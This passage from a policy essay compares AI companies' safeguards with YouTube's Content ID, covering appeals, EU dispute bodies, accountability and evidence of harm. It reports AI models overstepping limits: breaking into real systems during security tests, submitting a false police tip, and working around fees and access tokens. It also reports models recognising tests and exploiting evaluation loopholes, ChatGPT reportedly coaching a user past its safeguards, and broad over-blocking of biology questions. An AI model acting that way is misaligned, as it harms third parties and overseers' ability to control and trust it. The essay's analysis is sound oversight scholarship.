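The people an attack might hurt are not represented either. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft, has invited other companies to join, and asks for comments from academia, civil society and government. Anyone can send comments by email, but the companies decide whether to use them. This process falls well short of the consensus that Mueller and Yoo want from a standards body.

There is still a good case for starting with a small group, because these companies see real jailbreaks and a committee representing everyone might have taken years to produce a first draft. The draft also lets reviewers raise a provisional rating but not lower it, which guards against leniency. This protection is limited because whoever assigns the four scores can keep them low from the start, and the draft does not specify who that will be.

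### The charge of "regulatory capture"

Anthropic wants binding rules for the whole industry, and critics suspect it would benefit from them. In December 2026 Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Dario Amodei's plan for a federal law "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies can often bear regulation more easily than new ones. If audits and embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $100 million.

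Anthropic had argued in June that rules should be "applied equally across frontier model developers". Equal rules would address the complaint that it wants special treatment, but not the complaint about cost, because smaller companies would find the same bill harder to pay. ARI's plan would ease this problem by exempting companies that spend less than $100 million a year on training.

A better reply is that the plan would restrict Anthropic too. Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training and to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors, and a leading AI company has a lot to lose from both. Anthropic might lose more than its rivals if the limits applied only to the most advanced models, since other developers could then catch up, but limits that slowed everyone equally would keep the leaders in front.

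### Telling capture from caution

When a rule is both cautious and profitable, it is hard to tell why a company chose it. The motive is easier to infer when caution and profit conflict. Blocking almost all biology questions annoyed paying customers and gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over its rivals, so caution is the better explanation. Anthropic also narrowed the biology classifier once it could separate harmless requests more precisely. The limits on AI development affected very little traffic and hindered competitors, so Anthropic lost almost nothing by imposing them, whatever its motive.

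Anthropic's future decisions could reveal more about whose interests its restrictions serve. In cybersecurity, it treats a search for software weaknesses as low-risk once other widely available models can find them. If it applied the same principle to AI development, it would lift a restriction when rivals' models could give the same help. Keeping the restriction after that would suggest a commercial motive. So would refusing to exempt a developer whose safeguards an independent body had found to be as good as Anthropic's.

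YouTube says it restricts access to Content ID to prevent abuse. It could test this explanation by admitting a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and comparing their rate of false claims with that of existing members. If the newcomers made many more false claims, YouTube's fear of abuse would be justified. If not, the main remaining reason for excluding them would be cost.

Independent experts could check how companies apply the jailbreak scale by rating past jailbreaks without knowing whose models were involved, then comparing their ratings with the companies' own. If a company consistently rated jailbreaks of its own models lower than the experts did, but not jailbreaks of its rivals' models, the difference would be hard to defend.

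## Who can appeal, and what makes private rules legitimate

Even a company that writes its rules with good motives has to give people a reason to accept them. In work on the European Union in the 1990s, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf wrote that people may accept a rule because they had a say in making it or because it solves their problems well. Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the EU, later added the quality of the procedure, which depends on whether the rule-makers explain their decisions, treat similar cases alike and listen to objections.

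Scharpf's two reasons can partly substitute for each other. Hardly anyone votes on how much lead drinking water may contain, but most people accept the limit because it protects their health. Schmidt thought procedure was different, because a secretive or biased procedure can discredit a good rule, but a fair one cannot make up for a rule that fails or for people's lack of a say in it.

Good results do less to justify a rule when the people who bear the risk did not choose it. Suppose a power company owns a dam above a town and decides how full to keep the reservoir. Filling it higher earns the company an extra $2 million a year but adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of a flood that would do $1 billion of damage. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $1 million a year, which is less than it gains, while the townspeople's expected loss is $9 million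 a year. Yet the company has an 82 per cent chance of going twenty years without a flood, and throughout that time it could point to a perfect record.

A more careful company might keep the water low. The townspeople would be safer, but they would still depend on a choice the company could reverse the next day. Rost objects to this kind of unchecked power.

Mistakes in copyright enforcement are easier to fix, because an uploader can see a wrong claim and money can repair much of the harm. Good results could therefore do much to justify Content ID. AI companies are more like the owner of the dam, because their worst mistakes may hurt people who have never used the model.

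### Fear of disputing a claim

Uploaders had no say in the deals behind Content ID, and the procedure for disputing claims is also weak. The rights holder who made a claim judges any dispute over it first, and an uploader who persists risks a copyright strike. A rights holder can schedule a removal request seven days ahead, which gives the uploader a last chance to back down.

In 2020 EFF interviewed several established YouTube creators about how they deal with this. Harry Brewis, who makes long video essays, had prepared a two-and-a-half-hour review of an animated series. He uploaded it in 20-minute pieces to see what Content ID would catch, and every piece passed. But the complete video drew claims, and each new edit drew different ones. He spent a week and a half cutting every clip to five seconds or less, and paid a lawyer $1,000 to assess them. Disputing a claim seemed so risky to him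 that he had "never let anything get that far".

Todd Nathanson, who reviews pop songs, let record labels take the advertising revenue from all his videos and lived on donations from fans. He had some reason to be cautious, because he had received formal takedown notices only after challenging claims. The film critic Lindsay Ellis left hundreds of claims alone for years, at first because she did not know she could contest them. When she finally contested claims, she learned that she could have been earning the revenue.

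An opponent of copyright filters chose these few interviewees, so their accounts cannot show how common the fear is. They also make criticism and commentary, where the argument for fair use is strongest. But they had large audiences and knew the rules better than most. If they were afraid to dispute claims, someone with a new channel probably has more reason to be afraid.

YouTube responds that the process works for those who use it, since uploaders win most disputes. Ellis's experience partly supports this. But the win rate excludes uploaders who were too afraid to dispute a claim, and EFF reports that creators sometimes waited far longer than the official 30 days for a result. YouTube could measure the effect of this fear by promising a random group of uploaders that a dispute would never lead to a strike. If that group disputed many more claims than other uploaders and won about as often,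 fear must have been keeping uploaders from making valid disputes.

Some of the creators EFF wrote about got help outside the procedure. Ellis found the email address of a helpful YouTube employee, and Brewis complained on Twitter until the rights holder contacted him. This is unfair to people without contacts or followers, even when the outcome is right.

### Outside review in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions without going to court, including by appealing to the platform itself. In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions rather than legislation, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users have appealed to platforms 165 million times, and the platforms reversed 30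 per cent of the decisions users appealed.

Under Article 21 of the Act, a user can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. There are now eleven of these bodies (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*). Users pay nothing, and the platform covers the costs whether it wins or loses. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith, but the bodies' decisions are not binding.

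One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Its staff overturned the platform's decision in 74 per cent of the cases where they could examine the material, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). This figure covers only decisions that somebody disputed and material that the reviewers could obtain, so it is not the platforms' error rate.

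Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, gives a breakdown. The overall rate was then 59 per cent.

| What the user disputed | Cases the centre could review | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up a harmful post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

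In 72 per cent of its decisions that year, the centre found for the user by default, without considering whether the platform was right, because the platform had not sent the material. Nearly all disputes over suspended accounts ended this way. The platform can ignore a default decision. The centre examined the material and concluded that the platform had been wrong in only 17 per cent of decisions. Cooperation has remained poor. In the year to September 2026, the centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

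Whether a successful complaint changes anything depends on the company. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, asks platforms what they did after each decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok ended up treating the material as User Rights recommended in almost 90 per cent of cases, and Meta in about 13 per cent. People who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69 per cent of the time, compared with less than 7 per cent for Meta. Some of the article's writers work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms taking its decisions seriously, but that hardly explains such a large gap between two companies in the same dataset.

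In 2018 and 2019, the researchers Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested the original, stricter version of this idea by having people play a game that imitated content moderation. Platforms in the game made more accurate decisions when users could take a dispute to an outside body. But the body's decision was binding, and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won. EU legislators made decisions non-binding because they feared creating private courts, and they made the fee optional. No dispute body now charges users a fee, since they can choose a free competitor. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the present system.

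Sullivan and colleagues argue that free disputes reward quantity over quality. They too have a stake in this argument, because they work with a partnership of online platforms, which pay for every dispute. The concern is still reasonable, because a dispute body that depends on fees needs users to choose it, and users may prefer one that often decides in their favour. Similarly, an AI developer might prefer a lenient certifier.

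In November 2026 the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* concluded that the system was working but still developing, and that its effectiveness depended partly on good-faith cooperation. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked for public comments on the DSA, including its dispute settlement bodies.

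Appeals Centre Europe does not accept copyright disputes, so its figures do not measure how well Content ID works. But a similar body could decide Content ID disputes in place of the claimant. It would need to be much larger, because uploaders lost about 4.2 million Content ID disputes in 2025, almost 100 times the total number of disputes the centre received in a year. A small refundable fee, as in the experiment, might discourage weak cases. YouTube would also have to hold back any strike until the body had decided, or uploaders who feared one would still not appeal.

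### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta ignores most recommendations from User Rights but has agreed to follow the rulings of another outside body, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds through a trust. The Board has reviewed selected appeals about posts on Meta's platforms since 2020, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. It checks each decision against Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments, and Meta must carry out the Board's ruling, as the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains.

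The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, which Meta can decline. These recommendations could affect millions of posts that the Board will never see. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). In an earlier count of 317 recommendations, the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) found that Meta had carried out, was working on or said it already followed 74 per cent. The last category involves no change, so the percentage overstates the Board's influence.

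Because the Board chooses its cases, most people who appeal cannot expect a hearing. For its first five years, it also reviewed only posts, although losing an account usually does more harm than losing a post. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board raised "due process concerns" after its first review of how Meta disables accounts.

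The Board is better suited to correcting a bad rule, and the European bodies to correcting many individual mistakes. An AI company would need both kinds of review, so that a biologist who has lost access can have the case examined and someone can question the design of a classifier that flags half of biology.

### What a blocked user can do

AI companies do best at giving users notice. Anthropic tells users when it has switched models. OpenAI explains that its safety messages do not mean it has found a violation, which is useful reassurance for someone worried about losing an account.

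The AI companies give less detailed reasons. Users of Fable 5 can often guess what went wrong from Anthropic's list of restricted subjects, but this is harder if the cause was a line in a file. OpenAI suggests narrowing a blocked request and focusing it on defence or safety, but warns that rewording may not help.

Anthropic has no formal appeal for a blocked Fable 5 request, only a feedback button. At OpenAI, feedback does not immediately lift the checks on an account. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks someone's harmless work, they can write to its support staff, but the company does not promise a reply by any deadline or a review by someone independent of the original decision.

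Warnings about an account can be more serious, and OpenAI does accept appeals against them. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes using OpenAI's coding tool to build an export feature for his own company's software. About a day later he received a warning for "Cyber Abuse". He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the request or the rule involved, so he could not tell what to do differently. A reply on the company's behalf called the request for clearer information "useful feedback" but gave no timeline for providing it. This is one user's account, and OpenAI may have had evidence that he did not mention.

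There is a good argument for being somewhat vague about why a user was flagged. If an AI company told an attacker which phrase had triggered a classifier, the attacker could remove it and try again. An independent reviewer could still decide whether the flag was justified, because the company could show the reviewer the full reason in confidence and give the user only a general one.

Such a review would be too slow for a single request. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and a programmer with a blocked question needs an answer within minutes. Getting an answer from a weaker model is usually a better remedy for the programmer than an appeal. Independent review makes more sense for suspended accounts, repeated blocks and rejected applications for trusted access, where a mistake can make someone lose weeks of work.

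Waiting times matter for trusted access because an applicant may have a client waiting or a research deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI direct security professionals to trusted-access programmes on the help pages about their safety checks, but those pages don't say how long a decision takes. Article 21 gives Europe's dispute bodies at most 90 days to decide. The AI companies could set a deadline and publish how often they met it without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

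Users outside the United States have less influence over these decisions. The US government helps review applications for Anthropic's top cybersecurity tier, so a Spanish firm that wanted to test a Spanish power grid would partly depend on officials Spanish voters cannot remove. The same was true for everyone abroad who lost access to Fable 5 under American export controls. Both the United States and the country whose grid is being tested have a legitimate interest in who gets powerful hacking tools.

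European law does not yet fill this gap. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services under the Digital Services Act (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But it listed ChatGPT as a search engine, and Article 21 covers online platforms. Europeans who lose a ChatGPT account therefore apparently cannot go to a dispute body, as they could if they lost a Facebook account.

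### The people who never see the request

Every appeal route for AI safeguards serves people whom a company has blocked and does nothing for people who might be hurt because a classifier let a dangerous request through. By the time those people learn of an attack, it is too late for an appeal to help them. Appeals can even put them at greater risk, because if only blocked users can complain, a successful appeal can only loosen a safeguard.

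Social media is different because harmful posts are usually visible. In the year to March 2026, 39 per cent of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe came from people who wanted a platform to take something down. In 70 per cent of the hate speech cases it reviewed, the centre disagreed with the platform's decision to leave the post up. A conversation with an AI model is private, so the public would need protection that does not depend on someone noticing a particular mistake.

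Rost borrows a definition of accountability under which an outside body must be able to find out what a company did, make the company justify it and impose consequences. Publication can meet the first requirement, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that AI companies start there. A company would record each important decision before acting on it, including who made it, who challenged it and whether anyone could still stop it. The public would get a summary, and a supervisor would see the full record.

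For a safety classifier, that could mean publishing who set the width of the safety margin, when they set it, and what share of dangerous test requests got through. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than how many times somebody stopped a project. They also want companies to disclose how long they spend building a system compared with checking it.

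The paper examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This is encouraging for a company willing to go first, but the examples the paper emphasises, such as football referees and the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line, are ones that lasted. Companies may have lost interest in many other voluntary disclosures before these became mandatory. The paper accepts that a record alone does not create accountability, and proposes contracts and then laws as later steps.

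Outside inspection can do more than publication, because inspectors can see confidential tests and ask why a company chose one margin over another. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can currently "look and warn, but not stop". They want an outside supervisor with the authority to halt a system, and they want that authority tested in advance. This would be the most valuable change for the exposed public, provided the supervisor did not depend on the company for money or future work.

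Neither publication nor inspection gives the public a say in how much danger is acceptable. That is a question of values, and a vote could help to answer it. For example, voters could choose between a biology classifier setting that lets through 95 per cent of harmless questions and 2 per cent of dangerous ones, and a stricter setting that lets through 80 per cent and 1 per cent. Engineers would still decide how to build the classifier. A panel of a few hundred randomly chosen citizens might make this choice better than a referendum, since its members could question experts and see some confidential evidence. An elected legislature could also set the limit, as the government would under Hadfield's scheme.

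It would be hard to decide who votes. A biological attack could reach countries that had no part in choosing the limit, and an American vote would leave out most of the people at risk. An international agreement could include more of them, but it would take much longer than releasing a model. Voters would also be biased toward very strict limits, because most of them will never ask a model about virology and would lose little. Biologists would then have even more need of a fair appeal.

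## Whether the systems reduce the harm

Fair appeals and public votes can make a private system more acceptable, but they matter much less if the system doesn't work. Content ID is meant to stop copyright owners from losing money to unlicensed copies, and AI safeguards are meant partly to prevent attacks that could kill people. To know how well either works, researchers would have to compare the harm that occurs now with the harm that would have occurred without it. The companies mostly publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how much they have paid out or how often a filter blocked something.

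### What $12 billion in payments shows

By December 2022, YouTube had paid rights holders more than $9 billion through Content ID, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Content ID Copyright Claims Increased 25% in a Year*. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* puts the total two years later at $12 billion. Content ID made about 4.2 billion claims in those two years, so the increase of about $3 billion comes to roughly 70 cents per claim. This estimate is rough because older claims kept earning during the period and the new ones may earn for years.

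The time needed to negotiate a licence for one wedding video would cost far more than 70 cents. Content ID makes such small deals possible, and rights holders take the advertising revenue on more than 90 per cent of claims. In 2021 YouTube reported that it had paid the music industry more than $4 billion since March 2020, and that over 30 per cent of this came from material users had uploaded. The payments are good evidence that Content ID has created a licensing market that hardly existed before.

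Content ID's payments to copyright owners are poor evidence that it has reduced copying, because they grow when people upload more copyrighted work. When an owner claims a video and takes the revenue, the infringement may legally end, because the owner has arguably permitted the use. But the copy stays online, and the next uploader has little reason to behave differently.

Whether the owners earn more overall depends on what the audience would otherwise have done. Suppose 100,000 plays of a song in fan videos earn its owners $100, and the same number of plays on a subscription service would earn them $400. The owners gain as long as fewer than a quarter of the YouTube plays replace plays on the subscription service. Background music in a wedding video probably replaces very few, but a video that consists of the whole song may replace many.

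For a new film the losses can be larger. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that research by Krzysztof Franaszek found unauthorised uploads with more than 250 million views in total. More than 200,000 people had watched Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time it opened in cinemas. If all of them would otherwise have bought a $10 ticket, the lost sales would be $2 million, but surely not all of them would have. Some rights holders may have claimed such videos and left them up for the revenue, though a studio is very unlikely to do that with a film still in cinemas.

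YouTube's spokesperson answered that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in a year. That number is weak evidence that the system works, because a filter can flag billions of videos and still miss a large share of those it is meant to catch. Many of the misses in the audit of Content ID probably occurred because rights holders hadn't supplied reference files. But Disney is unlikely to have forgotten to supply one for a major release, so its films were more likely missed because uploaders altered the picture to escape matching.

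Much piracy also happens outside YouTube. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that rights holders asked Google's search engine to remove more than five billion web addresses in 2025, compared with 250,000 in a year about fifteen years earlier. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of the requests. The three most targeted sites all belonged to Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books.

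People never went to YouTube for pirated books, so the requests don't show that Content ID drove this piracy off the site. The number of requests is also a poor measure of how much people pirate, because pirate sites keep creating new addresses, software reports them, and about 35 per cent of the addresses reported in 2025 weren't in Google's index. But the requests do show that a good filter on one site leaves people many other places to look for pirated copies. Someone who can't find a film for free on YouTube may pay for it, give up or search elsewhere, and the published figures don't show how many people do each.

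### How well AI safeguards hold in tests

AI companies can test their filters better by letting experts attack them. Anthropic reports that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found blind spots in its safeguards. The testers also built software that refined a weak attack step by step until it became a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic used the results to strengthen its defences.

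A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. Others unlock only one harmful behaviour, or get answers that were probably harmless but fell within the safety margin. Anthropic said when it redeployed Fable 5 at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it, though experts were still trying. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive to develop, which would stop casual attackers and delay skilled ones.

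These tests support the view that the safeguards are hard to beat, although it was Anthropic that reported the US institute's praise for Fable 5. But a safeguard that is hard to beat can still prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help from other models. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the exploit code that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. Blocking the researchers' technique therefore made almost no difference to an attacker with access to any of the eight.

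A simple formula separates the two questions:

attacks prevented = N × b × (p − q)

The expected number of successful attacks that the safeguards prevent is N × b × (p − q), where N is the number of serious attempts, b is the share that the safeguards stop, p is an attacker's chance of success with the model's help, and q is the chance with the next best tool. Suppose there are 100 attempts, the safeguards stop 90 per cent of them, and the model would raise the chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent. The safeguards would then prevent 2.7 attacks. If a rival tool gave attackers a 4.5 per cent chance, the same safeguards would prevent only 0.45, and raising b to 99 per cent would add only 0.045.

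Attempts to break the safeguards help estimate b. Estimating p means testing the model with its safeguards off, and such tests have gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

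In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that a contractor had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the contractor's test environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the UK test and the three break-ins known at the time, and blames them on "a failure of operational security" and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

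In all these cases the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, and nobody had asked it to attack the real systems. The incidents are good evidence that such models can do damage, but weaker evidence that the safeguards work. Measuring how much harm the safeguards prevent would require repeating the same tasks with them on. A classifier trained to spot malicious users might not recognise a model that has misunderstood its instructions.

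Tests before release have also become less reliable in general. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release, and the company would have no reason to build a safeguard for it before then.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

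In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI's software had detected the account, and human reviewers closed it for breaking the rules. The reviewers also considered telling the police but did not, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

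The software therefore did roughly what OpenAI had designed it to do, more than seven months before the attack. When YouTube blocks a pirated film, the block ends the infringement on YouTube, but closing the ChatGPT account left in place whatever danger the shooter posed to the town. It did not even keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

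By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date in a conversation. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the account under these criteria. Global News asked OpenAI when it had made the change and got no answer. If the change came well before February, OpenAI could have used the new criteria to review accounts it had already closed. The minister, Evan Solomon, later asked for a review of this kind, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

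Survivors accuse the company of a more serious failure. In lawsuits described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), teachers, students and a principal allege that OpenAI knew of a planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. This conflicts with O'Leary's account, and the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT would be the best evidence for settling it. British Columbia has also sued, and its attorney general said OpenAI would not give the province the messages, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company has since lost an attempt to keep them secret. It also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards.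 If the logs confirm this, OpenAI's failure went beyond the decision not to call the police.

A call might not have prevented the shooting, and a policy of calling more often has drawbacks. If looser criteria led a company to report 10,000 accounts a year, and 5 of them belonged to people who would otherwise commit an attack, the police would have to investigate 2,000 people for each attacker. Most of those people would have done nothing worse than write something alarming to a chatbot. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues for openness about how companies make these decisions instead of more reports to the police (Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*).

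Openness would let outsiders see the threshold and how often the company applies it, but it would not settle where the threshold should be. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, points out that restricting who may use a chatbot does not settle this either, because a company must still decide what to do when it detects alarming behaviour from a permitted user.

### The Philadelphia tip

OpenAI noticed the account early but did too little about it, whereas Anthropic's main problem in Philadelphia was slow detection. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders. The model falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police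 on 7 October.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 9 to report it, so the delay was closer to three months, and faster reporting would have helped only a little. Anthropic needed better monitoring, or rules that prevented the model from sending the form. Claude had been inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit forms.

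The harm was small because the police department's system marked the tip as spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic's own safeguards did not limit the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of similar behaviour, including working around a fee or an access token to reach restricted data. The company judges that all the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

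Anthropic took even longer to find one of the four break-ins. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 security test records in July and found three of the break-ins. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of records the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

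The wider search is reassuring about past incidents, although it relied on one of Anthropic's own models to judge what other Claude models had done. It is weaker evidence that the company would notice the next incident in time to limit the damage. People whose systems a model has entered need to know within hours, before anything it changed or took causes further trouble.

### Grading the companies' promises

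Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

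The companies' frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies said in numbers how much risk they would accept. They also generally did not say which abilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for dangers nobody had thought of yet.

The grades measure how much outsiders could hold a company to. If a framework contains no limit on risk, nobody can show that the company has exceeded one. A company with low grades may still be careful, since it may take precautions it has not written down, and high grades would not prove that a company is careful.

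Some companies plan to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators first formally used them for nuclear power in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the name but little of the method. Aerospace engineers start the argument with the first design decisions and keep developing it until the aircraft is retired. AI developers mostly start once the model exists, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing too dangerous.

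Feakins and colleagues compare this with judging an aircraft engine safe because no planes crashed during testing. Engineers do test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but those tests are only one part of a longer argument that the engine is safe. Without the rest of that argument, a safety case can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision the company has already made.

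### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The chemical industry is a well-studied example of companies promising to do better. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American trade association for chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and worker safety. In its first decade the programme did not require outside inspections and had no explicit penalty for members that broke their promises.

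In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared how quickly members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme cleaned up between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. They used the figures on toxic releases that American plants have to report to the government. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some of the results suggested that they improved more slowly. One explanation is that a poor performer could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change little, because nobody would check.

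After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to inspect each reactor. INPO rates every plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. A bad rating can embarrass a chief executive in front of peers and raise the plant's insurance costs.

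INPO also has a government regulator behind it. In his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change much. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then successfully pressed the owner's board for new management.

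Reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s than at the start. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the regulator was tightening its rules in the same years and operators were gaining experience, so it is hard to say how much. Two industries are also too few to show which of INPO's features mattered most. The comparison does suggest that a promise without inspection or penalties is unlikely to change much, and Peach Bottom suggests that inspection works better when someone can close the plant.

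Today's voluntary AI commitments look more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies met President Trump and signed an agreement to police themselves, which he called "morally binding", ABC News reported. Either embedded evaluators or a law that let the government block risky training would move the companies closer to INPO.

AI companies share one of the nuclear operators' motives. An accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them, and a disaster involving one company's model could do the same to its rivals. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s sold electricity in separate regions and didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by opening their plants to inspectors from other operators. Anthropic would be much less comfortable with OpenAI's engineers examining its unreleased models. An AI version of the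 Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would probably need inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

### Where the comparison with copyright breaks down

Content ID is so well documented partly because copyright disputes are so common. It makes nearly 7 million claims on an average day, so YouTube could change a rule and know by evening how many videos it affected. Nobody can learn about catastrophes that way. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk of a catastrophe is below 1 per cent a year, going only by the absence of one, a company would need about 300 years without a disaster:

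0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

AI companies therefore have to learn from tests and near misses. The false tip in Philadelphia is useful for this because it did so little damage, provided the company finds and reports such incidents. Airlines have learned a great deal from near misses. YouTube has never needed to do so with Content ID, because it has millions of actual disputes to learn from.

Each copyright claim is also worth so little that a record label may be satisfied with a filter that catches most infringing songs. At 70 cents a claim, missing a thousand songs costs their owners about $700. If an AI safeguard missed one attack that did $10 billion of damage, the loss would equal the value of about 14 billion copyright claims, or nearly six years of Content ID claims. A safeguard that stops most catastrophic attacks may therefore still be a failure.

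YouTube can act automatically and wait for someone to object because it can undo most of its mistakes. An AI company can do the same when it wrongly blocks a request, but it cannot wait for a complaint when it gives a dangerous answer. Content ID is therefore a reasonable guide to treating blocked users but a poor guide to protecting everyone else.

AI safeguards also lack anything like Content ID's reference files. The nearest equivalent in biology comes later in the process, when DNA synthesis companies check each order against lists of known dangerous sequences. These checks can catch a familiar pathogen but may miss a redesigned one.

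The contrast with copyright is weaker for everyday misuse of AI, such as scams. Scams are frequent and each one usually does limited damage, so a company can count them to find out whether a new filter helps. Some copyright harms are also serious and hard to undo. A film that leaks before its release cannot be recalled, and Christopher Brady's false notices may have led to armed police arriving at someone's home. The comparison with copyright is most misleading for rare attacks that could kill many people, which are the main reason AI companies give for their strictest safeguards.

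### Models the safeguards don't reach

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are not designed to catch fraud, scams that involve no hacking, or the theft of cryptocurrency. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it does not consider others harmful. An attacker who needs several kinds of help may get some of it from Claude without triggering a classifier.

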